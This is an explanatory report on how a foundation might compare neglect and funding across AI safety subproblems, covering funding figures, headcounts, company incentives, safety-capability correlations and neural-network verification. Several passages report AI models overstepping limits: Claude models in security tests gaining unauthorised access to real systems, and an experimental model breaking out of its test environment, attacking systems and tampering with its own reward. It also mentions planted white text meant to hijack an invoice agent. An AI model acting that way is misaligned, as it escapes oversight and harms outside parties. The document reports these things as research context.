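More recent figures come from announcements. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports the research non-profit's funding commitments for 2025 and names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CSET and the AI Safety Fund. The total is about two thirds of what Open Philanthropy gave to the whole field in 2023. The announcement doesn't divide the money by supporter or by subject. The money is meant to pay for doubling a team of 15 researchers, a new technical governance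 division, fellowships for more than 20 people a year, and workshops.

Searching the announcement for "verification" would not help either. The word appears once, in a plan to develop ways of checking AI companies' claims about safety, which is different from checking that a system meets its specification. The closest phrase is "formal safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe and may or may not include proofs.

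### One grant counted three times

FAR.AI's list of supporters also shows how an analyst can easily count the same money more than once. The list includes the AI Safety Fund, a regranter, which collects money from donors and passes it on as grants. An analyst who adds the donations to the grants counts that money twice. The fund is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

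Suppose one of these companies gives the fund $1 million, the fund grants it to FAR.AI, and FAR.AI spends it on research into hostile inputs. The company reports $1 million of safety spending, the fund lists a $1 million grant, and FAR.AI announces $1 million of new support. Each report is accurate, but an analyst who adds them up gets $3 million, when researchers had only $1 million to spend.

Counting the same money more than once inflates some subproblems more than others. Suppose $1 million passes from a company to a laboratory that spends it on robustness, and an analyst counts it three times along the way. If a government pays a verification team $1 million directly, the analyst counts that money only once. Verification would then look three times as neglected as robustness, although both received the same amount. To avoid this, the analyst should count money at one point in the chain,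 usually the laboratory that spends it, because the company may not know which subproblem its money will go to.

Some funders get money from other funders, so adding up their grants can count the same money twice. About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money has come from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $3.1 million in 2023. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the American government's main funder of basic research in computing, announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. A total that includes both the NSF programme and Open Philanthropy's grants should therefore subtract $5 million.

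### What companies and universities spend

AI companies probably spend more on safety than philanthropists do, but they mostly don't disclose how much. By one estimate, four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the start-up Conjecture) spent a total of $32 million a year in about 2023 (range $19 million to $54 million). This figure came from multiplying a guess at the size of each safety team by the cost of an employee, taken as roughly twice the salary. The factor of two was based on the tax returns of two non-profits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages.

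This estimate converts a headcount into dollars, so the foundation can't use it to check the headcount. The disagreement about post-training also affects it. The estimate assumes $600,000 a year for each OpenAI and Anthropic staff member. At that rate, Arb Research's 500 people would cost $300 million a year, more than nine times the original total. Neither total properly covers the computers used to train and test models, which a company uses far more heavily than the two non-profits did. Arb Research reports that DeepMind's stated spending for the whole company was £1.3 billion in 2024, and that this leaves out most of the real cost, such as the computing for its Gemini models.

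Estimates for universities are even less certain. The same exercise put academic spending on AI safety, excluding grants from the specialist funders, at between $220,000 and $64 million a year. The low figure counts only academics in the effective altruism movement, whose donors fund much of the specialist field. The high figure includes other academics whose work is relevant. Formal verification and fault tolerance are mostly university subjects, so any claim that they receive little money depends heavily on which figure is closer to the truth.

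### Calls for proposals

Funders also publish lists of the research they want to fund, which have the advantage over grant totals of naming subproblems. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research across 21 areas, an average of about $1.9 million each, in a call that Arb Research includes in its review. The final split depends on who applies and how good the proposals are, so a listed area can receive nothing.

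The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) goes into more detail in the research agenda for its Alignment Project, which seeks researchers to work on named problems. One part, *Learning Theory*, covers how training shapes a model's behaviour. It has four headings, the last of which is adversarial and worst-case robustness. Verification, reliability and fault tolerance all appear in the questions under these headings, but none has its own heading.

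For reliability, AISI points out that some proposed training methods come with a proof that the model will be honest in all but a small fraction ε of cases. It asks how to keep the error rate that low in use, when inputs will differ from those in training. For fault tolerance, it asks whether there are ways to restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases, as the payment gate does. For verification, AISI wants guarantees about learning that apply to agents large enough to be useful, because existing proofs often concern idealised agents that nobody could build.

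AISI also divides its questions into established ones and ones where it is "not aware of prior work". The second group includes whether theory can limit the worst harm a system's mistakes could cause, given how much power an attacker has. Its examples of harm range from a typing error in a hospital discharge note to a recommendation of 100 times the right dose. The group also includes whether a model that checks its own output is provably safe on more inputs. The foundation would probably learn more about neglect from this division than from any headcount, since specialists have looked for work on a precise question and found none. They could still have missed work in another field. For example, engineers have long studied how to limit the harm from a failed component, and may not call it learning theory.

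NSF described safety more broadly in its call. It asked for systems that withstand conditions nobody anticipated, better ways to monitor those systems, and methods for inspecting their internal logic. A proposal on fault tolerance could have fit the first request, and a proposal on interpretability could have fit the last.

The table shows how much of this effort can be assigned to the three subproblems. An empty cell means there is no separate figure.

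| Source | Total | Verification | Reliability | Fault tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 headcount | about 620 FTEs | 1 FTE, or up to 16 after moving two groups | | |
| Arb Research, 2025 | | 10–100 FTEs | | Part of control, 5–50 FTEs |
| NSF programme, 2023–2024 | $20 million | | | |
| FAR.AI's commitments, 2025 | over $30 million | | | |
| AISI's learning theory agenda | | Named in questions | Named in questions | Named in questions |

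Reliability has no headcount, and no subproblem has a dollar figure. The empty cells don't mean that nobody pays for this work. NSF publishes summaries of the projects it funds, so the foundation could use them to assign each project to a subproblem. It could also ask the 20 largest organisations in the headcount how their staff divide their time. The answers would be rough, but they would replace the assumption that each organisation works on only one thing.

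### A claim of neglect based on a quick estimate

Funding comparisons can sound firmer than they are. One example is in Michael Dickens's review of neglected projects across AI safety, commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. According to the executive summary, which Rethink Priorities wrote, the review covers 34 areas and identifies 77 organisations. Its first finding is that work to get safety policies adopted, such as drafting laws and briefing politicians, is neglected. "Quick estimates" suggest that this work gets less than 10 percent as much money as research does.

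Dickens says in his introduction that he reviewed only two areas, advocacy about AI risk and the effects of AI on animals. He had three months, and spent only an hour on some topics. He also says he made no serious attempt to estimate how much work goes into research compared with policy and advocacy, though his sense was that research gets much more. The one figure he cites is Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there are three times as many governance researchers as governance advocates.

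The 2025 headcount allows a rough check. Its non-technical list has 79 FTEs in advocacy and 161 in research. The advocacy FTEs equal about 10 percent of the 781 in all research, technical and non-technical, which is close to the figure in the summary. But the list has another 223 FTEs under "governance", including 50 at the European AI Office, which applies the EU's AI law. If all 223 count as implementing policy, the proportion rises to 39 percent. The claim of neglect is therefore plausible for advocacy groups but much weaker for implementation in general.

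Dickens's argument for funding this work rests partly on the numbers and partly on the point that research reduces risk only if governments or companies adopt the results. A proof that the payment gate is sound does no good if no company installs the gate. This is a fair reason for the foundation to ask who will use the research it pays for, but it doesn't help with the choice between verification and interpretability, because both need someone to adopt them. Dickens chose not to compare technical subproblems. He thought some might be underfunded, but that he wasn't in a good position to find them and that many grant-makers were already looking.

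### When AI agents do some of the work

Headcounts assume that the amount of research depends on the number of people. McAleese tried to test this in 2022 with Lotka's law, an old finding about scientific publishing. Under this law, if C people write one article each, then about C ÷ Xⁿ people write X articles, where n is usually around 2. He found that n was about 2.3 on the Alignment Forum over six months, with about 80 people writing one post, 16 writing two and 6 writing three.

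His conclusion that doubling the number of researchers doubles the output follows directly from the formula, because every term is a multiple of C. It holds only if new researchers are as productive as existing ones and work in the same way.

Headcount is a less reliable measure of research effort when AI agents write code, run experiments and draft proofs. Arb Research's table of five leading companies puts safety staff at less than 5 percent of employees at the company with the highest share and less than 1 percent at the one with the lowest, with the remark "Not counting the AIs". DeepMind has a team for automating alignment research. One benchmark that Arb Research lists under guaranteed-safe AI tests whether AI systems can write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct.

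Under logarithmic returns, the foundation doesn't need to multiply each headcount by how much agents speed people up, because doing so doesn't change the value of the next person. Suppose agents make everyone in a subproblem m times as productive. The value of the work is then w·ln(mR), and its slope with respect to R is still w/R. The next researcher also has agents and adds m times as much work, but the field already has m times as much, so the proportional increase is the same as before.

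Headcounts are misleading when AI agents work largely on their own. Suppose ten people work on a subproblem, and agents that need little supervision do as much as another 90 people would. The total effort equals that of 100 people, so an eleventh person raises it by 1 percent instead of 10. A foundation that counted only people would overestimate the value of hiring that person by a factor of ten. It should count what the field spends on computing as well as on salaries. Companies rarely publish these figures, so the error will be hardest to correct where agents do the most work.

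The effect probably differs greatly between subproblems. Agents can work with the least supervision where a program can check the result, as when a conventional proof checker rejects a faulty proof without anyone reading it. Finding out whether a specification captures what a company wants is much harder to delegate to agents, because someone at the company has to say what they want. Every headcount described here would give the same figure for ten people proving theorems with many agents as for ten people interviewing accountants about which payments they would want to block.

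## Which work companies would do without outside funding

Counting the people who work on a subproblem doesn't show what would happen without the foundation's money. Suppose the foundation gives a university team $1 million to make bill-paying agents more accurate, and an AI company was about to spend $1 million on the same research. The company sees that the work is under way and spends its money on advertising instead. The foundation has in effect paid for the advertising, although it will record a successful research project.

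A grant's *counterfactual* effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. In the earlier invented example, the next unit of effort did 0.04 units of good in formal verification and about 0.0067 in interpretability. If companies would have done a fraction c of the verification work anyway, and they do nothing useful with what they save, the value of a verification grant falls to 0.04 × (1 − c). This is still more than the value of an interpretability grant until c reaches about five sixths, assuming companies would have done none of the interpretability work.

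A company might also do the same work without a grant, but three years later or without publishing the results. The grant's effect is then to get the work done three years sooner or to make the results public.

### The case for leaving reliability to industry

People often say that reliability is the clearest example of work that doesn't need philanthropy. Their argument can be set out like this:

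Premise 1: Customers want AI systems that work reliably, and can tell which ones do.

Premise 2: They pay more for reliable systems, so companies profit by supplying them.

Premise 3: The profit is large enough for companies to pay for the research.

Premise 4: The reliability that customers pay for is also the kind that prevents serious harm.

Premise 5: Outside money for this research mostly replaces company money, or adds very little to it.

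Conclusion: Philanthropists should fund something else.

Critch (2020) wrote in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* that robustness to changing conditions was unlikely ever to be neglected, because technology companies can't roll out AI products without it. Microsoft learned this when its early Bing chatbot threatened users under the name Sydney (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*).

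Premise 4 is much weaker. Suppose a firm sells the bill-paying agent to 1,000 companies. At each company, the agent mishandles 24 invoices a year, and each mistake costs $100 to fix, so the mistakes cost $2,400 a year. The agent also has a flaw that could let a fraudster take over the payment system. Each customer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a takeover each year and would lose $50 million, so the flaw costs an average of $5,000 per customer per year, about twice as much as the everyday mistakes. But a customer who tries the agent for a year will see the everyday mistakes and almost certainly not a takeover. Even across all 1,000 customers, there is about a 90 percent chance that a year passes without one, so a firm competing for customers will fix the everyday mistakes first.

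Better information wouldn't fully solve this, because other people may bear most of the loss. If $40 million of the $50 million falls on banks and suppliers, the customer's own share averages only $1,000 a year. A customer who knew all the odds would still pay more to remove the everyday mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents that harmed outsiders, in which Claude models meant to attack simulated targets in security tests gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

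Premise 3 fails for tools that every company can use. Suppose a library of proofs for AI agents would cost $10 million to build and be worth $3 million to each of five companies. Its total value would be $15 million, but no company would build it alone. They could share the cost through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, though each would prefer the other four to pay.

Independent testing is a different kind of exception, because a company can't make its own testing independent by spending more. Delaney and colleagues worry that companies will design safety tests that "appear rigorous but are in fact relatively easy to pass". Paying outside testers only partly solves the problem, since testers who set easier tests may get more business. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and philanthropists should support this work however much companies spend on it.

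Liability and regulation may make companies pay for harm to outsiders, and buyers of surgical robots or military systems may demand very high reliability. Where that's true, less of the work depends on outside funding. So the foundation can probably leave everyday accuracy to companies, but it has no good reason to expect them to deal with rare failures that mostly hurt other people, unless the law makes them.

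### Safer products or earlier ones

Critch went further and argued that research on robustness to unfamiliar inputs isn't very helpful even when it succeeds, because companies will mostly use it to release AI products sooner. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said Critch was assuming that companies release a product when its reliability reaches a certain level. Critch agreed that this was more or less his view.

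For example, suppose a company will release its invoice agent when it handles 99.9 percent of invoices correctly, which it expects in January 2029. The foundation pays for research that gets it there in January 2028. Customers get an equally reliable agent a year earlier, and society has a year less to prepare for it. The earlier release may well be a benefit for an invoice agent, but Critch was concerned about AI powerful enough to transform the world and perhaps threaten human survival.

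Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. They might release a product when the sum of its reliability and speed is high enough, so that better reliability research leads them to release a slower but more reliable product. His model can be made general. Let r be reliability, s speed, and a the weight that the company gives to reliability, and suppose the company releases the product when a·r + s reaches a fixed level. If r and s improve at the same steady rate and research adds an extra δ to r, the product's reliability on release day rises by

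δ ÷ (a + 1).

The rest of the gain goes into an earlier release. Half the improvement reaches customers as reliability if the company weights the two equally, but only a tenth does if reliability counts nine times as much as speed. Critch replied that reliability is "a strongly dominant factor" in real decisions, which means a is large. Neither offered data, but some of Critch's effect remains in Christiano's model for any positive a.

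Both models treat the company's standard as fixed, but Critch's own account of how research helps gives a reason to doubt that. He thinks technical work is useful mainly because it shows that demands on companies are feasible. Companies can more easily call a demand unreasonable when a solution is ten years away than when it is one year away. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, applied this to robustness. He argued that governments will probably require AI systems to have certain properties, such as not deceiving people into thinking they are human, and that developers will need robustness research to make these properties hold outside the training conditions. Research showing that 99.99 percent is achievable could therefore lead a regulator to raise X.

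Another commenter, Koen Holtman, had worked for a medical equipment company and doubted that regulators need to wait for new research. Medical manufacturers already have to document their development and quality checks, and regulators can keep a product off the market if they aren't satisfied. He was discussing interpretability, fairness and accountability, but if the same is true of robustness, raising X is mostly a political task and Critch's argument holds up better.

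Shah thought the underlying disagreement was about which risks are largest. He had estimated a 10 percent chance that AI systems pursuing unintended aims would cause an existential catastrophe if no special efforts were made to prevent it. He put the chance that low mainly because companies already have strong incentives to prevent one. A 10 percent chance still leaves a lot for a philanthropist to do.

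Critch didn't want people to avoid robustness research, and he thought students would learn from it. His argument is strongest for improvements that a company is waiting for. Companies don't delay a product over a flaw that customers won't notice for decades, so fixing that flaw changes the release date very little. Outside research is therefore least likely to speed up deployment when it addresses the rare failures that companies have little reason to fix.

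### What three companies published, 2022 to 2024

Delaney and colleagues studied what companies do without outside funding by collecting papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They looked through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with certain words in the title and a first author at one of the three. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and put each in the category that fitted best. The last column of the table gives their forecast of how company effort would change.

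| Category | Papers | Share | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Mostly sustained |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Mostly sustained |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Mostly sustained |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Mostly sustained |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Likely to lag |
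| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Likely to lag |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Likely to lag |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | Some growth |

Formal verification comes under safety by design, which covers attempts to build AI systems that are safer from the start, including by proof. Fault tolerance again has no row of its own, but fail-safes, such as a self-driving car stopping when it meets something unfamiliar, are listed under robustness.

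Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation, and the usefulness of its products. Training on human feedback helps with all three, since it makes chatbots less offensive and much more helpful. Robustness lets companies sell AI for higher-stakes uses. Companies may also keep robustness research private because attackers could learn from it, so it is probably less neglected than the count of ten papers suggests. Safety by design offers little to a company whose present methods still work, and the resulting systems might be less capable at first.

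Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. Delaney and colleagues thought companies would be wary of these because publicity about a deceptive model could alarm people, encourage regulation, and help show in court that the company knew about the danger. In multi-agent safety, it may be unclear whose system caused an accident, so no single company has much to lose.

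The comments on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a post that shared the study, show how unreliable the smaller numbers are. Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found that the data missed about half of his team's output. Delaney replied that the missing papers had no search terms in their titles and that DeepMind's website didn't link to them. Adding them by hand would have treated the companies inconsistently. But the rules were already inconsistent to some extent, because they included an Anthropic research update labeled as a paper on the company's website and excluded DeepMind blog posts that Conmy considered comparable.

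If everything on Conmy's list were added, interpretability would rise from 19 of 80 papers (24 percent) to 26 of 87 (30 percent) and would still rank second. But a search that misses half of a team's work could easily miss a small category entirely. The count of zero for multi-agent safety is partly an example, because Delaney and colleagues knew of several relevant DeepMind papers that their search had excluded, including one on a set of tests for cooperation between agents. In the same comments, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI control researcher, thought that safety research outside the companies had probably achieved more in total than research inside them.

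### How the forecast has held up

Developments since then fit the forecast for safety by design. The people and groups that Arb Research named under guaranteed-safe AI in 2025, such as LawZero and Max Tegmark, are outside the big AI companies. Delaney and colleagues had already noted that ARIA was putting £59 million into the area, so the foundation shouldn't treat a lack of company papers as a sign that an area lacks money.

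Control has also gone roughly as they expected. A commenter asked why they hadn't listed it among the areas likely to lag, since it had no papers and few obvious benefits for companies. They replied that companies would take it up if outside researchers first showed it was promising. By 2025 Anthropic had a control team. Outside research may not have been the cause, but if it was, early grants brought in company effort instead of replacing it. The same grants would add less now.

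The forecast for model organisms is harder to judge. In August 2026 Anthropic described training a model on 80 of its own training environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. In explaining its security incidents, Anthropic cited this result as evidence that its efforts to remove such environments had prevented worse incidents. So a reputational motive can favour this research, contrary to what Delaney and colleagues expected. But they allowed that Anthropic might be an exception, and one company's experiment doesn't show that others are doing similar work. A fair check of the forecast for multi-agent safety would repeat their search on papers published since July 2024, with fewer restrictions on titles.

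### When a company moves its own engineers

Companies can also change their priorities much faster than a foundation can make grants. Anthropic says that in early April 2026 its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, because the risks were growing faster. It temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and the product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort began before the July disclosures about Claude's unauthorised access.

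If the 150 engineers were away for an average of three months, they did about 37 person-years of work. An earlier estimate of safety spending assumed that each Anthropic employee costs $600,000 a year. At that rate, the work would have cost about $22 million, more than twice the foundation's budget. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the engineers worked on reliability.

Anthropic's security effort is good evidence that a company will spend a lot to protect its own models and customer data, but not that it will pay for research others can use. The results Anthropic lists are mostly changes to its own systems, such as blocking outgoing network traffic by default and retiring old infrastructure. It acknowledges that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and the three July incidents happened in that kind of environment. Anthropic has since drawn up practices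 for its outside testers, so it does supply some shared guidance, but only after something had gone wrong. The foundation would add little by helping Anthropic secure its network, but it might add more by paying someone independent to check whether test environments are sealed.

### Safety that comes with capability

Some safety improvements may need no safety funding, because they come with more capable models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a test for this in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

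They began with the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, with the safety scores arranged so that higher always meant safer.

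Spearman correlation compares rankings. For n models, if d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are no ties, it equals

1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)].

If five models rank the same way on safety as on capability, except that the top two change places, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent. Capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average, and Ren and colleagues treated a correlation below 40 percent as low.

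| Benchmark | What a better score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Handles questions that fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% |
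| Human jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite trick prompts | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked models' general capability. They advise researchers to focus on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow, rather than those that bigger models should solve anyway.

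The difference between robustness to naturally difficult inputs and robustness to attacks matters for Critch's argument. Image models that did better on ordinary photographs also tended to do better on naturally difficult ones (a correlation of 97.9 percent), but worse on images that an attacker had altered slightly (−41.8 percent). In the invoice example, a more capable agent will probably cope better with an unfamiliar layout, but it won't necessarily resist white text planted by a fraudster.

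The choice of measure can reverse the answer. Calibration means that when a model says it is 90 percent sure, it is right 90 percent of the time. This could help the invoice agent identify doubtful cases and send them to a person. Suppose one model is always 50 percent confident and right half the time, while another is always 90 percent confident and right 95 percent of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, adds the squared calibration error to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. The first model gets 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and the second gets 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05. The second model scores better despite its worse calibration because it is more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for calibration error alone.

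A high correlation between safety and capability doesn't show how far safety will rise. An agent's accuracy might improve with every generation and still level off well below what a payment system needs. Safety work may also account for some of the correlation, since a company that can afford a large model can also afford to train it carefully. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by testing base models, which haven't yet been trained to be chatbots, and still found a correlation of 69.7 percent for TruthfulQA.

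The 40 percent line is imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 70 percent, and the true uncertainty is larger because models from the same family aren't independent. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and correlations can change. Ren and colleagues suggest this happened with ANLI, which may have measured something separate from capability in older models. Anthropic's 2026 experiment is another reason for caution, because further training on flawed environments made a model more dangerous. A funder should rerun the calculation on current models before cutting a grant based on the result.

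The test also leaves out most of what the foundation wants to compare, because it covers only areas with established benchmarks. None of its benchmarks measures formal verification or the fault tolerance of a whole system. A low correlation with capability doesn't mean that companies won't pay for the work. Models don't automatically resist jailbreaks better as they become more capable, but companies still have a reason to fund that resistance, because a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon would embarrass them.

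### Whether researchers choose the easy problems

Outside funding adds the most when it goes to work that neither companies nor other funders would support. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks most of it goes elsewhere. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares the field to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that's where he can see.

Wentworth explains this mainly by selection. In his example, Alice spends a few months on the hard problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, produces some small results, and gets another grant. The field can fill up with people like Bob even if everyone is honest, because funders can see results much more easily than they can judge whether the results matter. Wentworth thinks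 something similar happens at AI companies, whose leaders adopt whichever view of safety lets them keep building. He also suspects that many researchers briefly notice the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, and switch to something easier. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, he says the most common way to avoid the hard parts is to leave them to a future AI.

If Wentworth is right, a funder who counts results will overestimate how tractable easy work is and underestimate how much of it would happen without funding. He assumes that most of the field works on the wrong problems and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. His selection model doesn't establish that these problems are the wrong ones, and he says the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

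A later reviewer of the post made this the main objection, writing that much of what Wentworth criticises is "actually correct prioritization by tractability". The formula rightly gives a hard problem a low tractability score. Wentworth's best answer would be that progress on the easy parts is worth nothing if the hard part stays unsolved, as in the earlier case of safeguards that work only in combination. That answer holds only if the easy work doesn't help solve the hard part.

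Commenters on the post disagreed about this. One compared Wentworth to the linguists and computer scientists who insisted that neural networks were making no progress on real language understanding, long after the networks had started to work. Wentworth replied that he didn't mind a field in which 90 percent of the work is bad, but that in alignment the bad work also attracts the most followers. He wanted research general enough to stay useful when other parts of the problem change. The two agreed about interpretability, which Wentworth said would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have.

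He proposes recruiting people with the technical background of a physics PhD and letting them form a mostly separate community. Other commenters pointed out that theoretical work often lacks feedback on whether it is making progress, and that funders have little evidence to judge by if good research produces nothing they can recognise for years. A foundation could fund work that makes a hidden problem visible, which a commenter on *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* considered valuable under a wide range of assumptions. For example, if researchers can demonstrate a rare failure in the invoice agent, its maker can no longer assume that customers will never hear of it.

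## Formal verification and verified implementation

An engineer who wants to prove something about the invoice system first has to choose which part to prove it about. She could choose the neural network inside the agent, whose learned weights turn an email into a decision, or the ordinary software around it (the payment gate, the ledger and the operating system they run on). Or she could ignore how the agent works and check what it produces, such as a program it writes to match invoices with orders, or its list of payments for the week.

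These jobs differ greatly in difficulty, and AI has made some of them much easier since 2025. The survey that ranked formal verification 54th of 76 areas mainly covered verifying the network, which is the hardest of them.

### Proving something about a network

A neuron multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and in a common design replaces a negative total with zero. One neuron in a small fraud detector might compute

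y = max(0, 2a − b + 0.5).

If a ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and b from 0.1 to 0.3, then y = 2a − b + 0.5 is smallest at a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, where it equals 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0. It is largest at a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, where it equals 1.2 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.6. If the detector raises an alarm whenever y is above 0.9, the minimum of 1.0 proves that it will raise one for every input in the range. A million random tests couldn't prove this, because the range contains infinitely many inputs.

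A verifier can pass ranges like this from layer to layer until it reaches the network's output, but they tend to become too wide. Suppose two neurons both output the same value between 0 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But a verifier that tracks only each neuron's range must allow for one being 0 while the other is 1, so it computes a range of −1 to 1. This range is correct but useless, and the excess width builds up over many layers.

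One remedy is to cut the range of x into pieces and treat each piece separately. Two halves narrow the answer to between −0.5 and 0.5, and 100 pieces to between −0.01 and 0.01. But a network with five inputs, each cut into 100 pieces, has 10 billion combinations to check, and a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs.

A verifier can keep each neuron's formula as well as its range, so that x − x cancels to 0. This becomes inexact when a neuron's total could be either positive or negative, because the graph of max(0, x) bends at zero and the verifier has to enclose the bend between straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, the lowest straight line that stays above the graph is (x + 1)/2. At x = 0, this line gives 0.5, although the neuron's real output is 0. Treating positive and negative x as separate cases removes the error, but doing this for 20 neurons can produce about a million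 combinations.

### What the tools could verify in 2026

Researchers test their verifiers against each other in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit within which the tool must prove the property or find an input that violates it. The table shows some of the networks.

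| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for questions to a chatbot | 4,000 | 30 | Same answer for a whole region of similar sentences |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about which turn to advise |
| Power-grid planner | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Breaks the grid's limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
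| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | Same label if between one pixel and all of them change |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led at the University of Illinois and combines formulas with splitting into cases. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Researchers design the problems around what tools can handle, so this success rate doesn't apply to networks in general. For example, the transformers have the same basic architecture as a language model, but their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow. A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times larger. The 138-million-parameter classifier dates from the 2022 competition and was still the largest network four years later. It accounts for only 18 of the problems, some of which involve changing a single pixel.

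The chatbot filter is the closest of these to the invoice agent. Its designers took sentences, such as one asking whether the user is talking to a robot, generated rewordings, and used a language model to turn each one into numbers. The tool then tries to prove that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains those rewordings. A company could filter its email for false notices about changed bank details in the same way. But a fraudster would look for a wording outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

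Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. One image classifier, trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel, labelled 83.5 percent of its test images correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved that no change of that size would alter the correct label for 66.0 percent of the images. Training the same design to resist changes of up to 8/255 lowered the figures to 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

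A faster verifier would recover only part of this loss. In the first case, the tool ran out of time on 6.6 percent of the images, so the proved share could rise to at most 72.6 percent. The network labels another 10.9 percent correctly, but a small change makes it mislabel them, so only a better network would help there.

A tool's reported proof may also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The judges catch a false proof mainly when another tool finds a counterexample, because the rules don't yet require proofs that an independent program can check, a requirement Ladner and colleagues list as a longer-term goal. Many of the tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a proof with almost no margin might not hold for the running network.

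AI has made these tools easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the coding agent Claude Code to write a verifier in two months. It came second, settling 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. This is good evidence that engineering is less of an obstacle than it was, but the tool mostly uses known techniques, and the gap between these networks and a language model is about as wide as before.

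### Proofs about ordinary software

Ordinary programs are much easier to reason about than neural networks because they have a modular structure that networks lack. The best-known example of a verified program is still the seL4 kernel. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), its proof shows that the whole C program meets its formal specification and never crashes.

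The original seL4 verification involved about 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code (Lin 2026, *Paper Notes*). The proof took about 11 person-years specific to seL4. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, programming, new research and new tools. The group thought it could repeat the work in under 10 person-years. For comparison, it cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a demanding conventional certification, which would have cost about $8.7 million and given less assurance.

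If a person-year costs $200,000, 25 person-years cost $5 million and 10 cost $2 million. Proof might therefore be cheaper for this kind of software, although the comparison comes from advocates of proof and rests on a rule of thumb. Lines of proof are an even rougher guide to cost. *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) criticises researchers who measure effort by the ratio of proof size to program size.

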